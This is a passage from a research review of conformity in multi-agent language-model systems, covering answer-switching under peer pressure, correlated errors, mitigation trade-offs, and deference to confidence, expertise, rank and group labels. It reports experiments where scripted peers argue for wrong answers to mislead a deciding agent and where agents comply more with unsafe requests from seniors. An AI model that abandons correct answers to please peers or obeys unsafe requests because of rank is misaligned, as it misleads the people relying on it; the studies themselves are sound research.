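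Chance accounts for some of the switching. The five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and they still disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions in three identical requests, and two answers to the same question differed 22.4 per cent of the time. The wording of a second request also affected the result. When the model could see its earlier answer, it changed 8.8 per cent of its answers if told to answer again and 16.7 per cent if told to reconsider. These rates are lower than the 37.0 per cent above partly because they cover every question in the set, including those on which the agents all agreed.

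No single correction for instability works for all models. On contested questions from the main dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. When Qwen3-Plus could see peers' answers, it changed 47.8 per cent. Subtracting its solo rate from its rate with peers would give Qwen3-Plus a conformity of minus 26 points, even though 169 of its otherwise stable answers changed to a peer's. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have restrained a model that was very unstable on its own.

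In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three identical agents on three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. In a matched control, each agent went through the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses. Of the groups that started out divided, 94 to 99 per cent were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36 per cent in the control. Most of the convergence therefore depended on seeing the other agents' responses.

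Batra and colleagues also found that changes after reading peers' messages differ from those that happen without peers. In cases where an agent eventually changed its answer, they interrupted it before it had written any reasoning and made it answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the eventual new one in 65.4 per cent of discussion cases and 22.3 per cent of control cases. The other two models showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Reading the peers' messages was often enough to change the agent's answer, and the agent wrote its justification afterwards.

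The two kinds of control measure different things. Batra and colleagues' control, like Hao and colleagues', removes both the peers and their words. The difference it reveals therefore includes any effect the same words would have with no names attached, which Hu and Qu found to be large. An experiment would need both kinds of control to separate the effects of instability, the text and the speaker.

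### The agent's own earlier answer

Experiments also differ in whether the agent can see its earlier answer. In many early benchmarks, the group question starts a new conversation that doesn't include the first answer. Hu and Qu, and Hao and colleagues, kept that answer visible, as live discussions usually do.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) mainly examines whether agents that yield still represent their original view internally, but it also found that the result can change greatly depending on whether an agent's first answer stays in the transcript. Agents completed factual statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The researchers kept only the statements that an agent had completed correctly alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong completion, and the agent answered again. One version kept the agent's first answer in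 the transcript, and another replaced it with "(answer submitted)". A third removed the first turn altogether, so the agent spoke for the first time after its peers.

| Model | Yielded with its earlier answer visible | Yielded with it hidden | Yielded with no earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

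The visible and hidden versions used the same questions and peers and differed only in the text of that one earlier turn. Qwen3.5-4B looks like the most independent of the four models when its earlier answer is visible and the most conformist when it is hidden. Ni and Zou treat the comparison as exploratory because they had not registered a prediction about it. Llama-3.1-8B instead yielded less when it could not see its answer. It was also the only model they ran in chat format, with the peers' statements inside the user's message, so the reversal may come from the format as much as from the model.

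An agent that can see its own earlier answer might stick to it because the answer works as a commitment, as the signed sheets seem to have done for Deutsch and Gerard's students, or because it is one more statement in the prompt supporting the correct answer. A labelling experiment by Batra and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They took prompts that contained an agent's own previous response and a disagreeing peer's, and swapped the two texts so that each appeared under the other's label. When the text supporting an answer carried the agent's own label, the odds of that answer against its rival were about 2.1 times higher in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 times higher in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 times higher in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the agent's own response to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference.

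So these models give extra weight to whatever the prompt presents as their own earlier view, even when another agent wrote it. This may help explain why Kumarappan and Mujoo's model yielded so often to wrong arguments labelled as its own. It also makes resistance harder to interpret, because an agent that holds out against three colleagues may be weighing the evidence, or it may be staying consistent with the view attributed to it earlier in the prompt.

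### Drifting together in open-ended talk

Agents can also grow alike when there is no question to answer. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic, task or roles. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from where it started, which the paper calls semantic collapse. To compare agents with humans, the researchers gave agents six questions from Reddit and measured how far each conversation moved from its opening. On a scale where 0 means no change in meaning, the human threads averaged 0.51 and the agents 0.37.

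When Kong and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct agents less inclined to flatter, conversations among three of them stayed as low in diversity of meaning as before. They were testing whether mutual flattery keeps diversity low, since agents that keep endorsing each other's remarks have little reason to raise anything new. They used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity. They first recorded how this activity differed between answers that matched a person's stated views and answers that did not, then pushed the model away from the matching pattern while it wrote. On test questions, this cut the model's preference for matching answers by 58 per cent.

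The result counts against sycophancy as the main cause, but evidence from one small model is not conclusive. The steering left more than a third of the original bias in place. It also made the model contrary in odd ways. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model began its answer with "No" and then called the sum a mathematical fact. The researchers also derived the pattern from agreement with a person's opinions, which may differ from whatever makes an agent go along with its peers.

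Kong and colleagues tested the role of peers more directly with a simpler control, in which single agents read only their own earlier output. These agents also moved away from their starting point at first and then levelled off, much as the groups did. Kong and colleagues suspect this happens because a language model builds on the text already in front of it, so themes that dominate early in a conversation keep returning. Since agents level off even with no peers to please, levelling off in a group is not by itself a sign of approval-seeking.

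## When is giving way to the group a mistake?

Giving way is a mistake when the peers' answers are weaker evidence than the agent's own grounds for its view. An agent doesn't know which of its answers are correct, so even when it weighs the evidence well, deferring to its peers will sometimes lead it into an error and sometimes correct one. Most of the rates reported so far cover only the cases where yielding led to an error. Judging whether agents yield too readily also requires knowing how reliable their peers' answers were and how often yielding would have helped.

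### What a peer's answer is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an agent is 70 per cent sure of A. A peer who is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, says B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written as odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{peer says B})}{P(B \mid \text{peer says B})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1$$

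The first fraction on the right is the agent's original odds on A. The second is how often the peer would say B if A were correct (30 per cent) divided by how often it would say B if B were correct (70 per cent). Their product is 1, so the agent should now be 50 per cent sure of A. If a second, independent peer with the same record also says B, the agent should multiply its odds by 3/7 again. Its confidence in A should then fall to 30 per cent, and it should answer B. "Independent" means that, whichever answer is correct, a mistake by one peer does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

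Now suppose the second peer copied the first. It would have repeated whatever the first one said, so its message adds no evidence and the agent should stay at 50 per cent. But in both cases the transcript shows two peers saying B.

The difference grows with the size of the group. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of A should lower its confidence to 39 per cent when four independent peers of this kind all say B, but only to 89 per cent if three of them copied the fourth. The testing agent in the release-date example has an easier decision, because it knows that none of its colleagues has seen the log. Their votes may reflect other considerations, but they are not evidence about whether the upgrade works.

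### When peers share their mistakes

Peers who don't copy each other can still be dependent if they rely on the same source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. If one has examined the accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers, their agreement is strong evidence. If all three relied on the same credit-rating report, their agreement is much weaker evidence, however different their arguments sound. Bara proves that the analysts' reports alone are not enough to tell these cases apart reliably.

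Bara also had language-model agents report on invented documents, then combined their reports as if each were independent. With one report, the resulting range of estimates contained the true value 94.0 per cent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, this fell to 26.3 per cent, because the range had become far narrower than the evidence justified.

Groups made of copies of one model are especially prone to this problem, since the copies share their training as well as any documents. Their agreement mainly shows what that model usually answers. Following the group can still help a copy whose first answer was a fluke, but it can't correct a misconception they all share. Shared errors may also be unusually persuasive, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer more often when they already consider it plausible.

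Mixing different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often pick the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

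A standard formula estimates how many independent sources a group is worth. If the errors of *k* sources are normally distributed with equal variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, the group is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten models that judged which of two answers was better. Even a unanimous verdict from all ten was therefore worth only about 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That figure is rough, because forecasts of yes-or-no events do not have normally distributed errors, and a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

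An agent can also discount agreement too much. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and told them how strongly reports from the same source tended to err together, which was enough to calculate the exact probability. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to count each source only once brought its estimates closer to that probability when the reports were copies, but moved them further away when the reports erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in the independent case, and their estimates became worse.

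In most conformity experiments, the agent has no information about how its peers reached their answers, and some models ignore such information when they have it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models accepted many more false claims when three outlets reported them instead of one, even with a note that the reports shared a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account.

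### How closely models follow the arithmetic

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, problems much like the one about A and B. In the investment version, a start-up belonged to one of two equally likely categories. The model received a private clue, then the opinions of one to three advisers. The clue and each adviser were right 70 per cent of the time. Medical and legal versions used less reliable clues and advisers.

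Zhong and colleagues used the models' responses to estimate how much weight the models gave to each kind of evidence. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a higher weight means the model overrated the evidence.

| Task | Accuracy of each clue and adviser | Choices that followed the private clue when the evidence was balanced | Weight on the private clue | Weight on advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
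| Investment | 70% | 61% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 40% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

In the investment task, the models leaned towards their own clue and were slightly too cautious about all the evidence. When the evidence favoured one option, they chose it at least 85 per cent of the time in every task. They overrated the advisers only in the legal task, where each adviser was barely more accurate than a coin toss.

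Zhong and colleagues call this last result normative-like, but nothing in the prompts rewarded agreement. A simpler explanation is that the models assumed a "legal expert" was more reliable than the stated 55 per cent. The tasks also differed in subject, so the effect may not come from uncertainty.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a larger departure from Bayes' rule. A model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after advice that contradicted its answer, but only about 1.1 times as much after advice that supported it. The model was overreacting to disagreement in particular, since a general tendency to overrate advice would have increased both ratios.

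Ordinary questions come without stated probabilities. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, estimated a model's uncertainty by asking it each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of its answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Here *p(a)* is the share of runs in which the model chose answer *a*. Entropy is 0 when every run gives the same answer, 0.47 when two answers split 90 to 10, and 1 when they split evenly. Guo and colleagues then asked the question again with fewer options. After the model chose one, they suggested another option, which was always wrong, and asked it to either keep its choice or switch. The suggestion came from a user, not from peers.

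The seven models usually switched more often on questions where their answers had varied. On economics questions, the average switching rate was 10.1 per cent where answers had not varied (zero entropy) and 37.6 per cent where they had. For GPT-5.4, the only frontier model in the study, these rates were 5.5 and 21.9 per cent, but its rates on medical diagnosis were almost equal (16.6 and 18.1 per cent).

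Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and argue that ordinary tests overstate sycophancy by including questions about which the model is uncertain. Leaving out those questions lowered the average switching rate only slightly, from 12.6 to 10.1 per cent in economics and from 31.3 to 29.0 per cent in diagnosis. "Pure sycophancy" is too strong a label, because a model that gives the same answer 100 times may be consistently wrong and could have good reason to reconsider. In the main test, the user also only asked the model to consider another option, without endorsing it, so the model had no user opinion to flatter. Zero entropy does make it unlikely that random variation between runs caused the switch.

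### Resistance and Receptivity

A more direct approach is to test the same models with both wrong and right peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) did this with 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from MMLU, 427 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, and 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, which models answer in their own words.

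Each model first answered every question alone. For the questions it got right, the prompt then included a particular wrong answer attributed to other AI assistants. Resistance is the share of these questions on which the model kept its correct answer. For the questions it got wrong, four assistants all gave the correct answer, and Receptivity is the share on which the model switched to it.

The 19 conditions consisted of the solo answers, five levels of opposition from wrong peers, one test with correct peers, and six methods of reducing conformity, each tried with both wrong and correct peers. These are the averages without any such method:

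| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the answer of one wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Switched to the answer of four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Resistance to four wrong peers | 75.3% | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| Receptivity to four correct peers | 59.1% | 70.0% | 95.1% |

(The second and third rows do not add up to 100 per cent because models sometimes gave another wrong answer or none.)

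Models yielded most on SimpleQA, whether their peers were right or wrong. A sensible agent would behave roughly this way, because it can often work out part of a science problem but cannot check a date it only half remembers.

Hussain and Nielbo argue that peer influence caused most of the switches, because the models moved to the peers' answer instead of spreading across the other options. However, they had no control like Hu and Qu's, so part of the effect may come from the stated answer rather than from the peers.

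A model's knowledge predicted its resistance to the group better than its size did. Models with higher accuracy on MMLU gave up fewer of their correct MMLU answers (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters a model uses for each word had almost no relationship with conformity (+0.01). Across MMLU's 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. A model's resistance also varied between benchmarks. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up only 1.8 per cent of its correct MMLU answers, the lowest rate of all, but 63.0 per cent of its correct SimpleQA answers.

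Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. On GPQA, the models averaged 36.9 per cent, which is what a model would score if it knew the answers to 16 per cent of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest. Luck would then account for 57 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 12 per cent on MMLU by the same estimate. An agent that gives up a correct guess because four peers agree on another answer has not made a mistake in reasoning, even though its score drops.

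To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had also kept against one wrong peer. Faced with four wrong peers, the models changed 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. These figures may underestimate how often models abandon answers that were not guesses, because the filter also removes any such answer that a model gave up when one peer disagreed. But they show that guessing does not explain all the switching.

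### Why telling agents to stand firm also blocks corrections

An instruction that makes an agent hold its ground could improve the group's work or merely make the agent stubborn. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods, four of them adapted from Zhu and colleagues and from Weng and colleagues. The table gives the change in percentage points from having no method:

| Method | MMLU Resistance | MMLU Receptivity | GPQA Resistance | GPQA Receptivity |
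|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate: one peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation: focus only on the question | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona: be a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
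| Reasoning: work through the question first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

When Hussain and Nielbo plotted Resistance against Receptivity, the first five methods and the version with no method fell close to a single downward-sloping line on each dataset, which they call the Resistance–Receptivity frontier. A method that raises Resistance only by moving agents along this line makes them reject right peers more often as well as wrong ones.

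Reflection produced the largest gain in Resistance on MMLU, 7.9 points, but lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points. It would therefore improve an agent's accuracy only if the agent was right when its peers were all wrong at least about twice as often as it was wrong when they were all right. A study that tested only wrong peers would have missed the drop in Receptivity.

The Bayesian example shows why the trade-off exists. An agent that has to answer at once has only its own first view and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can change how much weight the agent gives to each, but it adds no information about which is right on this question. Even Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo designed to favour neither side, fell on the trade-off line.

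The Devil's Advocate result fits this explanation. A dissenter who gave another wrong answer made little difference, but one who gave the correct answer cut switching on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found a clear benefit from wrong dissenters in two models, but it evidently does not extend to most of these 23.

Working through the question can add new evidence. On 20 MMLU subjects where the answer can usually be derived, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, step-by-step reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. On the other 37, which mostly require recall, it changed neither significantly. GPQA answers can often be derived too, but these models seldom managed to do so, and reasoning lowered their Receptivity by 10.0 points on that benchmark. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, so the MMLU result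 is more tentative, although a rater who knew nothing of the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

Other experiments found the same trade-off. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small models to reflect after reading their peers' answers. Reflection reduced harmful switches (correct to wrong) from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent when all the peers were wrong, and beneficial switches (wrong to correct) from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent when all the peers were right. Hao and colleagues gave an instruction promoting independence to the 20 per cent of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful and beneficial adoptions both became rarer, and accuracy did not detectably change.

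### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

In Hussain and Nielbo's figures, models accept correct answers from four peers more often than wrong ones. Qu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from tests with six scripted peers and 2,500 questions. In their baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six peers wrong raised harmful switches by 47.3 points, from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent. Making all six correct raised beneficial switches by 18.8 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

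Much of that contrast comes from the baseline, where the correct answer already had the most votes, which helped models keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. For example, with unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its correct answers and 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of who was right. Yet its harmful switches rose by 91.4 points from the baseline, while its beneficial switches rose by 42.6.

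Across all four models, the final rate of harmful switches (62.9 per cent) is still higher than that of beneficial ones (51.5 per cent). Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Random switching would also produce a higher harmful rate, because any switch away from a correct answer is harmful, while a random switch away from a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one in three chance of being beneficial. On questions that the models had first got wrong, 56.8 per cent of answers moved to another wrong answer when all the peers backed it, slightly more than the 51.5 per cent that moved to the correct answer when all the peers backed that. These models therefore seem to have responded mainly to agreement among their peers and hardly at all to whether the peers were right.

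Hao and colleagues used answers that other GPT-4o agents had actually given, so an agent with a wrong answer did not always have a correct peer to learn from. They counted 295 harmful and 349 beneficial switches among agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Whether the agents look easier to mislead or to correct depends on what one divides these counts by:

| Agents included | Harmful switches | Beneficial switches |
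|---|---|---|
| All 1,466 with a correct first answer; all 1,811 with a wrong one | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| The same, but counting wrong agents only if a peer was correct (920) | 20.1% | 37.9% |
| As in the row above, with equal peer support for the first answer | 24.4% | 33.1% |

Of the 1,811 wrong GPT-4o agents, 891 had no peer with the correct answer, so they could not have adopted it. Including them, as the first row does, makes the agents seem very slightly easier to mislead than to correct. Leaving them out nearly doubles the beneficial rate. The last row also adjusts for correct agents tending to have more peers on their side, and the rate of beneficial switches is still 8.75 points higher than the rate of harmful ones.

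The first row is useful for predicting what these groups will do, since a lack of correct answers limits what discussion can achieve. The last row is a fairer measure of how an agent treats the answers it sees. Neither row is directly comparable with Qu and colleagues' rates, because their scripts always supplied a correct peer when they measured corrections.

The two studies' results are more similar when no peer shares the agent's first answer. In that case, a GPT-4o agent with four peers gave up a correct answer 68.4 per cent of the time and replaced a wrong answer with the correct one 60.1 per cent of the time. When three of the four peers shared its first answer, the figures were 6.3 and 18.9 per cent. A single dissenting peer was thus three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a correct one, although the agents saw only answers, not arguments. Perhaps the agents recognised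 the correct answer when they saw it, or had been less sure of their wrong answers.

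## Do agents defer to the participant who sounds most confident or expert?

Agents tend to follow the participant who gives the stronger argument or whose stated track record is better. But in the broadest test, sounding certain made peers less persuasive. A colleague who seems expert usually speaks firmly, gives reasons, talks at some length and mentions a title, so to find out which of these has an effect, an experimenter has to change only one of them while keeping everyone's answer the same.

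### Certainty and reasons

Hussain and Nielbo had four scripted peers give the same wrong answer and varied only how they worded it. In the plain version, the peers used short statements such as "The answer is A" and "I believe it is A". In the certain version, they said "I am absolutely certain the answer is A." In a third version, they stated the answer and added a reason: "It aligns with the standard interpretation."

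| How the four wrong peers spoke | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| "Absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| With a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

(The figures are shares of correct answers that switched to the peers' answer.)

Claiming certainty reduced switching in 21 of the 23 models on MMLU and GPQA, and in all 23 on SimpleQA. Giving a reason had a much less consistent effect, increasing switching in 14 models on MMLU, 12 on GPQA and 16 on SimpleQA. The reason, "the standard interpretation", gave almost no information about the question, so its small effect is weak evidence of how models respond to real arguments.

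Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a peer's stated confidence as a reason for suspicion. That is possible, but they tested only one phrase, and it was rather emphatic. Only wrong peers expressed certainty in their tests, so models may discount certainty just as much when the peer is right.

It would be reasonable for agents to discount a peer's claim of certainty, because agents claim certainty whether or not they are right. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4o agents' stated confidence averaged 99.45 out of 100 when they were correct and 97.20 when they were wrong, so a peer's report of being 99 per cent sure gave the others almost no information about whether it was right.

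An agent can also express more or less certainty without changing its wording. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer that agents exchange. The paper notes that agents may not use the scores well when they see them, and adds training that rewards both accurate scores and good use of other agents' scores.

### Stronger arguments and longer ones

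Other researchers report that expert-seeming and long-winded peers have more influence. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read answers and justifications from five peers, then make the final decision. Some peers answered honestly, while others had instructions to argue for a particular wrong option.

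Ko and colleagues varied expertise by changing the model that wrote the misleading arguments. With three misleading peers out of five, a deciding agent running on Qwen2.5-7B answered 29.9 per cent of difficult academic questions correctly when those peers ran on the same model, and 22.6 per cent when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A deciding agent running on Qwen2.5-14B scored 37.4 per cent when the smaller model wrote the misleading arguments and 31.3 per cent when the larger one did.

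Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the deciding agent saw only the arguments, with no label. A stronger model presumably argues more persuasively for a wrong answer, and it may also be more reliable at following the instruction to argue for one.

Ko and colleagues also suggest that models are more easily swayed by models from their own family. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 22.6 per cent when it was misled by Qwen2.5-14B, but only to 25.2 per cent when it was misled by GPT-4o, a generally stronger model. However, Google's Gemma3 12B, which is from a different family, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 22.2 per cent.

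The length test used a single misleading peer, whose justification was extended from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, a benchmark that uses short stories about people to detect stereotyped answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points when the story gave enough information to answer the question, but almost nothing when it didn't and the right answer was "unknown". Longer justifications can also contain more invented reasons, so length itself may not have caused the drops.

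Three misleading peers were told to stress their expertise, argue in a logical style or appeal to the reader's emotions. These styles had no additional effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-14B lost accuracy on academic questions when peers claimed expertise or argued in a logical style. All three styles lowered its accuracy on the unsettled BBQ stories, by up to 7 points, but none lowered it on the settled ones.

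None of this contradicts the result on certainty, because Ko and colleagues never compared speakers who sounded certain with speakers who spoke plainly. They instructed the misleading peers to be forceful in every condition. In one prompt, they asked for an argument that would "sound confident, logical, and impossible to doubt".

The deciding agent was also instructed to combine its peers' views into one conclusion, so it was arguably doing its job when it reported an answer they all shared. When all five peers were misleading, Gemma3 12B's accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 37.3 to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent it would get by guessing. Given the agent's instructions, these figures probably overstate how much an agent with its own view would defer to its peers.

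Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for stronger models in live debates in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents argued for and against proposals such as a universal basic income, and after each of three turns a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the most persuasive debater. In some debates a larger model faced a smaller one from the same company. Choi and colleagues had each model in a pairing argue both sides, so that the neutral agent's own leanings would cancel out.

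Averaged over both arrangements, the neutral agent sided with the larger model in 67 per cent of turns when that model debated one smaller model, and in 62 per cent when it debated two. But the neutral agent's task was to pick the more persuasive debater, and the topics had no correct answers. Its choices show that it found larger models more persuasive, which need not involve deference.

These two studies most likely differ from Hussain and Nielbo's in the content of the arguments, since the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's study offered no real argument. Stronger models don't need live interaction to have more influence, because they still had more in Ko and colleagues' study, where peers never replied to anyone. Length explains little of that advantage either, because the stronger models' justifications were typically fewer than ten words longer.

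A more direct test by Batra and colleagues supports this explanation. They took messages from peers who disagreed with an agent and removed either the reasoning or the line stating the final answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer line alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer, relative to the agent's own, by about 1.8, while the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning often reveals the answer it leads to, so the second figure doesn't isolate the effect of argument, but the comparison shows that the bare answer had less influence than the reasoning.

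Batra and colleagues then traced the influence inside the models by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text, to the disagreeing peers' messages. This removed the messages' entire effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 80 per cent of it in Qwen3.5-9B, because that model also carries information forward by another route. The method blocks all the disagreeing messages together, so it confirms that they changed the agent's preference but cannot show whether any one speaker was decisive.

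### Titles, track records and rank

Batra and colleagues also kept a peer's message the same and changed a short description of its source. The peer was either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how each change multiplied the odds of the peer's answer relative to the agent's own:

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
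|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor, record unknown | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
| From poor to strong record, ordinary person | 1.75 | 2.40 | 6.72 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

In all three models, the track record mattered more than the title, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This is sensible, because a record on similar questions is better evidence of reliability than a job title. When a prompt gives a title but no record, a model may infer the record from the title, which could explain why Hu and Qu's panel of expert professors added 12.9 points to the speaker-free floor.

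Rank differs from expertise because it can give one colleague authority over another. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments in an existing collection of conversations, and GPT-5 judged whether it succeeded.

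The persuader succeeded more often in the senior role in all six models. Its success rate rose from 25.0 to 30.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.7 to 18.2 per cent in GPT-5. Agents also complied somewhat more often with unsafe requests from a senior. In GPT-5, they complied 7.4 per cent of the time for a senior and 5.2 per cent for a junior.

Role-play could account for differences of this size. A model playing a teacher may be writing what a teacher would plausibly say to a principal, as its prompt asks. Vijjini and colleagues also fixed only the opening of each conversation, so an agent playing a principal may then have argued differently from one playing a teacher.

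### Peers of the same kind

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether models favour peers from their own group. Twelve open models answered questions from nine tasks after seven scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer. The prompt told the model which group it belonged to and put a group label beside each peer's answer. One version divided the participants into blue and green groups for no stated reason. Another contrasted AI assistants with humans, and a third the model's own family with GPT models.

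| Grouping | Adopted the wrong answer of its own group | Adopted the wrong answer of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

With no groups in the prompt, the rate was 13.3 per cent. It is safer to compare the two columns with each other than with this baseline, because both come from prompts that describe the groups in the same way.

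The arbitrary colours produced the largest difference, so the effect does not depend on any real similarity between the model and its peers. Telling the model that its peers came from its own family raised the rate only from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Most of the effect came from the model discounting the other group, not from it following its own group.

Group labels also changed the effect of a correct objection. Models adopted their own group's wrong answer 21.4 per cent of the time when one member of the other group gave the right answer, compared with 16.7 per cent when nobody objected. This difference disappeared when Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering. Reasoning also halved the baseline to 6.7 per cent. The average rates with reasoning were 8.1 per cent for the model's own group and 5.6 per cent for the other,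 neither significantly different from the baseline.

In another test, Soffer and colleagues replaced the group labels with a credential. Models adopted the wrong answer 19.6 per cent of the time when the peers were "safety-aligned" and 6.2 per cent when they were not. Safety alignment has no obvious bearing on whether a peer can solve a logic puzzle, so the models seem to treat it as a general sign of reliability.

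### When one agent really is the expert

In the tests above, expertise is either a label or an impression that an argument gives, and the supposed expert is often wrong. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) instead gave one agent in each team of four knowledge that the others lacked. The agents first answered independently, then shared their answers and talked for four rounds in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

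Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The expert received the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden information about the candidates. The error is the total number of places by which the items are out of position. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini.

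| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

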